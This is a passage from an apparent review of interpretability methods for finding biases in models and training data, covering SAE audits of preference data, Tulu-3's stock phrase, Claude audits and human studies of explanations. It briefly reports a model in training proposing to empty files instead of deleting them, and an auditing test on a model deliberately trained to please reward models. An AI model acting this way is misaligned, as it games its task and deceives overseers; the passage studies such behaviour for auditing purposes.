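Some dependence on gender may also remain. Gender accuracy was 54.0% after ablation and 52.0% after retraining, slightly above the ideal 50%. Features below the threshold could carry some of this information, as could the SAE's error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, also lists absorption among the failure modes of SAEs, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one's role. For example, a feature for female names might be inactive on "Mary" because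 another feature handles that name. A reader would see only female names in the feature's examples and have no sign that "Mary" was missing.

### A preference against refusals

SAE features can also help people search a dataset for patterns before anyone trains a model on it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer a person preferred. Developers use this data to train reward models, which score a chat model's answers during its training.

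The researchers used a text-embedding model to convert both answers in each pair to lists of numbers, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small SAE on the differences. The SAE had 32 features, about four of which were active on a typical pair. A language model described each feature from five pairs with large activations. Because a description can depend on which examples the model sees, another model checked each one on 300 new pairs, and the researchers dropped descriptions that didn't match the feature's activations. They estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for the difference in length.

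One of the seven datasets came from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from chat models and vote for the better one. The feature with the largest effect was refusing the user's request, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. Many of the refusals in the pairs with the largest activations were appropriate. One answer declined a toxic request, the other often complied, and people overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

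This suggests that a reward model trained on LMArena will prefer unsafe answers. To test this, Movva and colleagues trained one reward model on the original data and others on copies with the recorded choice reversed for up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest refusal activations. They measured accuracy on the safety questions of a separate benchmark, where random guessing would score 25%. The model trained on the original data scored 8.9%, and the one trained with 1,000 reversed choices scored 46.2%. Accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

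The original score is far below chance, which supports the predicted failure. The improvement shows that these pairs can strongly influence the reward model. But reversing a choice both removes an example against refusing and adds one in favour of it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the original failure those 1,000 pairs caused. Deleting them instead would help to answer this. Even the best version got more than half the safety questions wrong.

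Earlier work had already found that training on LMArena data makes models less safe, so the feature mostly helped to explain a known problem. It also identified the pairs to change, which a low benchmark score can't do.

Another dataset, Community Alignment, shows how a correct description can still be misleading. Answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, and the example pairs suggest this was because sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the people choosing between the answers described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability in general, even when a user asks about it. The researchers warn of this but don't report testing it. They also recommend looking at examples across a range of activations.

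### "I hope it is correct"

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) in effect ran a practice audit of Tulu-3, a chat model that had already been released. They found a suspicious pattern in its training data and followed it through to the model's answers.

They ran the text through a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of its SAE features were active in each document. The features therefore describe the text as Llama represents it and are not evidence of what happens inside Tulu-3. Researchers can use the same set of features to examine data for many models.

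Jiang and colleagues used normalised pointwise mutual information to find pairs of features that often occur together. For features with frequencies p and q that occur together with frequency r, it is ln(r/pq) / −ln(r). A value of 0 means the features occur together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always occur together. Suppose that in 10,000 examples, 400 prompts contain lists, 300 answers express hope, and 240 examples have both. By chance, about 12 examples would have both, so r/pq is 20, and the measure is ln(20) / −ln(0.024), or about 0.80.

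A high value isn't necessarily interesting, because related labels such as "dog" and "pet" naturally occur together. So the researchers looked for pairs with high values but dissimilar labels. As a test, they mixed ten texts with planted patterns, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, into 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the patterns. A language model asked to look for unexpected correlations found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

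In 10,000 examples of Tulu-3's training data, features for mathematics, lists and the typesetting language LaTeX in the prompts co-occurred with features for hope in the answers. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language model they used for comparison had missed this pattern.

Reading the data was essential because the labels alone would have been a poor guide to the problem. The label "hope" might have meant encouragement to students, or characters in word problems who hoped for something. The roughly 61,500 labelled features also form nearly two billion pairs, so some odd pairs will look strongly related by chance.

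The pattern in the data was clear, but Tulu-3 might not have learned it, or might have learned it only for certain prompts. The researchers compared parts of the training data and identified five properties of prompts that might trigger the phrase. They then wrote new prompts with different combinations of these properties and recorded Tulu-3's answers. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase for problems with several parts and a character, such as a person in a word problem. It also used the phrase when such problems were about programming instead of mathematics, at least at intermediate difficulty. It used the phrase less often for single-part questions without a character.

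Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another chat model built from the same base model, never used the phrase, so Tulu-3's use of it probably doesn't come from the base model. Retraining Tulu-3 on data without the phrase would test the cause more directly.

It is debatable whether the phrase is a flaw, because Tulu-3's developers may or may not have wanted Tulu-3 to copy it. It came from a formatting instruction they had given to the model that wrote the training examples. The phrase is harmless in a maths answer, but the same steps could reveal harmful behaviours.

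### Audits of Claude models

There is also some less detailed evidence from Anthropic's own models. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an automated process flagged training transcripts in which SAE features had activations at the 99th percentile. In one transcript, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. A percentile cutoff will flag something even in harmless data, so a flag is only a reason to read the transcript. This example also concerns the model's behaviour during training, and the summary doesn't trace that behaviour to a flaw in the training data.

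Researchers used a different tool in a case that does involve faulty training data. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's activations in sentences. For one English prompt, the descriptions suggested that the user was really a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to guess that the training data contained English prompts with answers in other languages, which they later confirmed by finding such examples. SAE features don't appear to have contributed.

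The Decoder also describes a test in which AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to have a flaw. The agents had to identify the flaw's underlying cause, a tendency to please reward models. They succeeded in 12% of runs with NLAs, even without access to the training data, but almost never with SAE tools or by talking to the model. This task was harder than finding the stock phrase in Tulu-3, because Jiang and colleagues could search the training data directly and read the passages their features flagged.

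## Do the examples help people find a bias they were not told about?

In most of the cases so far, the researchers who read the examples already knew about the bias or had a good idea of what kind to look for. Experiments on users give a better idea of what other people can learn from examples. Some test whether people can predict a neuron's activation, which they do well after seeing real photographs. Others test whether people can detect a bias in a model, which is much harder when nobody has told them what the bias is.

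### Choosing the photograph that activates a channel

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people can predict activations in InceptionV1, the network with the curve neurons. Each trial used one channel, with its activation averaged over the whole image. Participants saw nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, they thought activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

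In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 92% when the reference images were real photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images made by the method from *Feature Visualization*. Without reference images, it was close to 50%. Participants were also more confident with real photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

Borowski and colleagues had included real photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that the photographs did better. The comparison may favour real photographs, because the two pictures participants chose between were also real. The researchers reply that people mainly want to explain how a network handles natural images. That is a good reply for anyone looking for dataset bias, since the failures that matter will usually happen on real photographs.

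A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied what the display contained. With a single strongly activating image as the reference, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and 64% for a synthetic image. With the nine most and nine least activating images, it was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Showing more images and adding the least activating ones both improved accuracy. Three participants said the least activating images were important to their decisions. Between the two experiments, accuracy with the same display hardly changed for photographs but fell by ten points for synthetic images, so the size of the photographs' advantage is uncertain.

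Participants who were familiar with neural networks did about as well as those who weren't, although a study of 23 people could easily miss a modest difference. If the result holds, a company wouldn't need specialists to read a neuron's examples.

The task was deliberately easy, with the two photographs taken from opposite ends of the activation range. The 92% therefore doesn't measure how well people can predict activations in the middle, where many of the blond men in CelebA were. The researchers propose testing pairs with more similar activations next.

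### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

A person can also do well on this task without knowing what causes the activations. Suppose a neuron in the duck-and-hen classifier detects flat bills, but a participant thinks it detects water. The strongly activating photographs all show ducks, 95% of them on water, and the weakly activating ones all show hens, 1% of them near water. If the participant picks the photograph with water, and guesses when both or neither have it, they will be right 97% of the time.

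In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, many of the same researchers used a task that this participant would fail. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the channel more strongly. If one square covers the duck's bill and the other covers water, someone who thinks the neuron detects water will wrongly choose the copy with the bill covered.

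This task is closer to causal understanding because it requires people to predict the effect of an intervention. In the first task, participants can rely on anything that usually appears with the cause, but in the second, both are in the same photograph and participants have to decide which one matters.

The researchers placed squares of 90 by 90 pixels where they lowered the activation most and least. They recruited 50 people online for each type of reference image, and each person completed 18 main trials. The table compares the results with those of the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

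| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| None | About 50% | 60% |

Showing real and synthetic images together did no better, and neither did blurring all but the most important patch of each real photograph. Real photographs lost their advantage, but synthetic images didn't gain one, even though they are supposed to be good at isolating the cause of an activation.

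People scored 60% without any references because some of the answers are easy to guess. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered is correct 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform patch, such as a piece of blue sky. Reference images raised people's scores by only about seven points.

We can compare the two tasks with a simple model in which the references let a participant work out the answer in a share k of the trials, and in the rest the participant does as well as someone without references. For real photographs in the first task, 50% + 50% × k = 92%, so k is 84%. In the second task, 60% + 40% × k = 67%, so k is about 18%.

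Some of this difference probably comes from how hard the trials were. Two copies of one photograph can have similar activations, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap between the activations grew. A square of fixed size may also cover only part of what affects the activation. Carelessness among the recruits is a less likely explanation, because two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only one to six points higher.

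These results matter for bias because the suspicion that a network uses the water is a claim about causes, and people seem to be poor at judging such claims from examples, whether real or synthetic. Anyone with access to the network can instead test the claim directly by covering the water and recording what happens to the activation.

### Adding the other end of the range

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) ran a similar prediction task with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. The model saw two photographs and predicted which one activated an SAE feature more. The researchers sampled 1,000 features and chose five pairs for each, looking for photographs that were similar overall but had very different activations. This makes the task harder than telling apart photographs from the two ends of a channel's range.

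The researchers varied the evidence that the judge received about the feature. "Bottom examples" are images with low activations. For the interventions, they raised or lowered the feature's activation inside the network and used a decoder to turn the result back into an image. They tested two image encoders on two bird datasets, one car dataset, and ImageNet. The first two columns of numbers are for the encoder DINOv3.

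| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | ImageNet | Average of all eight settings (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top examples and interventions | 68.2% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Top and bottom examples | 73.0% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

Adding bottom examples to the top ones raised average accuracy by about five points, while adding interventions raised it by about one. Bottom examples also take less work, since the researchers had to sort the images anyway to find the top ones. Written descriptions did worst, even though the same model had written them from top examples, so someone who reads only a feature's automatic label probably misses useful information.

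Interventions can still help when examples are ambiguous. One feature's top and bottom examples suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fitted a prominent tail or a bird in flight. Raising the feature's activation turned the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature represented colour. Gu and colleagues conclude that interventions and examples provide complementary evidence. The table supports this, as adding interventions to the top and bottom examples improved accuracy in seven of the eight settings, though the gains were small.

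One reason may be that the edits were unreliable. For features of this type, they changed the feature in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. A judge who sees a tail turn white may therefore be looking at a side effect. Better decoders could make this kind of evidence more useful.

A model's accuracy is only indirect evidence about people. Fatigue doesn't affect GPT-5.6 Terra's comparisons of photographs, and the model may detect different details than people do. But both studies found that examples from the low end help, so the result is more likely to apply to people too. Neither study showed its judges examples from the middle of the range, so the results support displaying both ends but can't show whether a full dataset distribution is better.

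### What it costs to check a description

Someone who has described a neuron may want other people to check the description against all inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three paid raters judge whether each image fits the description would cost about $600 per neuron-description pair. At that rate, their planned comparison of 180 pairs would have cost $108,000. They reduced the total to $720, or about $4 per pair.

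Choosing informative images gave a 30-fold saving, as described earlier, and a better way of combining the raters' answers gave a further fivefold saving. In a trial with clear descriptions such as "lizard", raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem when the thing described is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show a lizard. One rater would correctly say yes to about 87 of them and wrongly say yes to about 1,287 of the others, so only 6% of the yeses would be right.

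A majority vote doesn't solve this. If two raters say yes and one says no, the no cancels one yes, and the chance of a lizard is again 6%. If all three say yes, it is 75%. The researchers calculated these probabilities with Bayes' rule and used them instead of simple votes. They also tried replacing the fixed starting chance of a lizard with an estimate for each photograph from an image model that takes little compute.

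This calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If a photograph shows a rubber lizard, all three may make the same mistake, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than calculated.

With these savings, the researchers compared several ways of describing neurons in two vision models. Linear Explanations, an earlier method by two of the researchers, did best overall, ahead of recent methods based on language models. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts.

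### Biased models and people who were not told

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested bias detection directly. They trained classifiers for X-rays of hands and knees and for photographs of dogs, and planted a spurious feature (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in one class. To check whether a model relied on the feature, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as biased if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the class with the planted feature, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10% to that class.

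They then asked 200 people to judge dog classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious features. They compared three types of explanation with a control condition that showed only the model's predictions:

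- **SmoothGrad** is a saliency map averaged over many noisy copies of a picture.
- **TCAV** measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept that someone has chosen in advance, such as floppy ears.
- **Influence functions** rank training images by how much each one is estimated to affect the model's error on one test image.

The table shows the median ratings. An explanation that reveals the bias should lower the biased model's rating but not the normal model's.

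| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: biased model | Told: normal model | Told: biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led uninformed participants to clearly reject the biased models. The ratings support this, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but the explanations may still have had some effect. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, uninformed participants rated the biased model a point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. Influence functions seem to have made people more doubtful of both models.

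Even informed participants rejected the biased model only when they had TCAV. This makes sense because TCAV can test for a concept, such as stripes, only after someone names it, so a person has no reason to test for stripes unless they already suspect them.

The ratings only indirectly measure whether participants found the bias. A participant could give a biased model a 3 because its saliency maps looked messy, or notice the stripes and still think the model was good enough. The researchers also asked participants for their reasons, and counting how many named the planted feature would be a more direct measure.

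Saliency maps can also suggest a bias that a model doesn't have. On hand X-rays with a hospital tag, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. Maps from the biased models scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. Maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. Someone who sees the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a model uses it when it doesn't. For blurred backgrounds, even the biased models' maps scored only 0.13 to 0.21.

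None of the three explanation types is a dataset distribution. Influence functions are the closest, because they show real training images in ranked order. But the ranking depends on one test image instead of a neuron's activations, and people look only at the top of it, so they don't see how the content changes further down.

Influence functions depend on a test image, which matters a great deal when the bias is unknown. They can reveal the hospital tag if the test image has one, because the most influential training images will then tend to have tags too, but someone who doesn't suspect tags may never choose such an image. Sorting the training set by a class's logit needs no test image, and if nearly every training image in the class has a tag, so will nearly all the top examples. The reader would still have to notice the tag and wonder about it, and a blurred background would be easier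 to miss. The study is a good reason for caution about dataset distributions, but it doesn't show that they would fail in the same way.

### What a trained classifier finds in explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged these results, arguing that the similarity scores used alongside the user study are hard to interpret. For example, one score compares the explanations of biased and normal models on images without the spurious feature, and a high value should mean that the explanations reveal nothing about the bias. Saliency maps made of noise scored 0.996, but ideal maps designed to expose the bias scored almost the same, at 0.991.

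They replaced the human user with a classifier trained to tell whether an explanation came from a biased model. For each planted feature, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. The classifier learned from labelled explanations from 70 models of each kind, then judged explanations from the other 30 of each. If the explanations contain no usable information about the bias, the classifier's accuracy should be about 50%. The ranges below cover three planted features: a small square, a stripe and noise.

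| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts read from the model's activations | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, a set of coloured three-dimensional shapes, saliency maps revealed the bias even for images from unrelated classes that didn't contain the planted feature. The classifier was right about at least 98% of these maps, although a person would see nothing obviously wrong with them.

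Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about spurious features, but that people can't see this information. Their finding is compatible with the user study, which measured what people could do with the explanations. Their finding also suggests that better tools could make some of the information visible.

However, the classifier had a large advantage over a person who doesn't know the bias. Nobody described the planted feature to it, but it learned from 140 labelled models, half of which had the same feature as the biased models in the test. A person inspecting a single model has no labelled examples to learn from. A test closer to that person's situation would train the classifier on models biased by squares and stripes, then check whether it recognises models biased by noise.

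### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments gave people a neuron's full dataset distribution and asked them to find a bias they hadn't been told about. Workers in Singla and Feizi's study identified spurious neurons in ImageNet classifiers, but they were asked whether each neuron focused on the main object or on something else, so they knew what kind of problem to look for.

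Good results on prediction tasks can't fill this gap. A person who learns that a neuron responds to ducks on water can predict its activations well and never see the water as a problem. To find the bias, the person has to pick out that neuron from many others, realise that water doesn't make a bird a duck, and expect the model to make errors when the water is missing. A controlled experiment could test the whole process:

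1. **Train pairs of models.** Plant a different bias in each of several training sets, such as a background, a small mark, a blur or an accompanying object. Train one model on each biased set and another on a balanced version. Use counter-spurious examples to confirm that only the first model relies on the planted feature.

2. **Use the same photographs for both.** Run both models on the biased training set and build a display from each model's activations. A participant who notices only a pattern in the photographs will tend to report it for both models. One who learns something from the activations should report it more often for the biased model.

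3. **Assign participants at random.** One group sees random photographs, another sees top examples, a third sees top and bottom examples, and a fourth sees examples from every level with the count for each bin. Every group gets the same number of photographs and the same amount of time.

4. **Ask for a failure hypothesis.** Participants describe a kind of photograph that the model will get wrong and name the wrong answer it will give. The instructions don't mention backgrounds or any other type of bias, and they say that some models may have no unusual weakness.

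5. **Test each hypothesis on the model.** People who don't know which group a participant was in collect new photographs that fit the description, along with similar ones that don't. The hypothesis counts as correct if the model makes the named error much more often on the first set.

The last step is important because people can easily draw confident general rules from a few examples. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) show this in *EXSUM* with a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had an attribution score of 0.48, so it pushed the model clearly towards "positive". A reader might conclude that every word more positive than "memorable" has at least that score, but this was true for only 3.1% of such words. To make the rule right about 90% of the time, Zhou and colleagues had to lower the minimum score to −0.01, which made the rule too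 loose to be very informative.

Participants' answers on the balanced models would give the false alarm rate. Suppose participants with the full distribution name the planted feature for 60% of the biased models and 50% of the balanced ones. They would find most of the patterns in the data but would be poor at telling which models use them. That could still help someone clean a dataset, but it would be much less help in deciding whether a model is safe to use.

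If people find 30% of the biases from random photographs and 45% from the full distribution, the experiment would need about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that each person judges one biased model and that the significance threshold is the usual 5%. Four groups would need about 650 people, compared with the 200 in the study by Adebayo and colleagues.

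The first version could show only the output neuron for each class. A later version could let participants search the hidden neurons, which is closer to a real audit but also requires them to find the right neuron. The comparison with random photographs matters most in either version. If the group with the full distribution did no better than the group with random photographs, sorting the data by activation would have been no more useful than looking through it unsorted.
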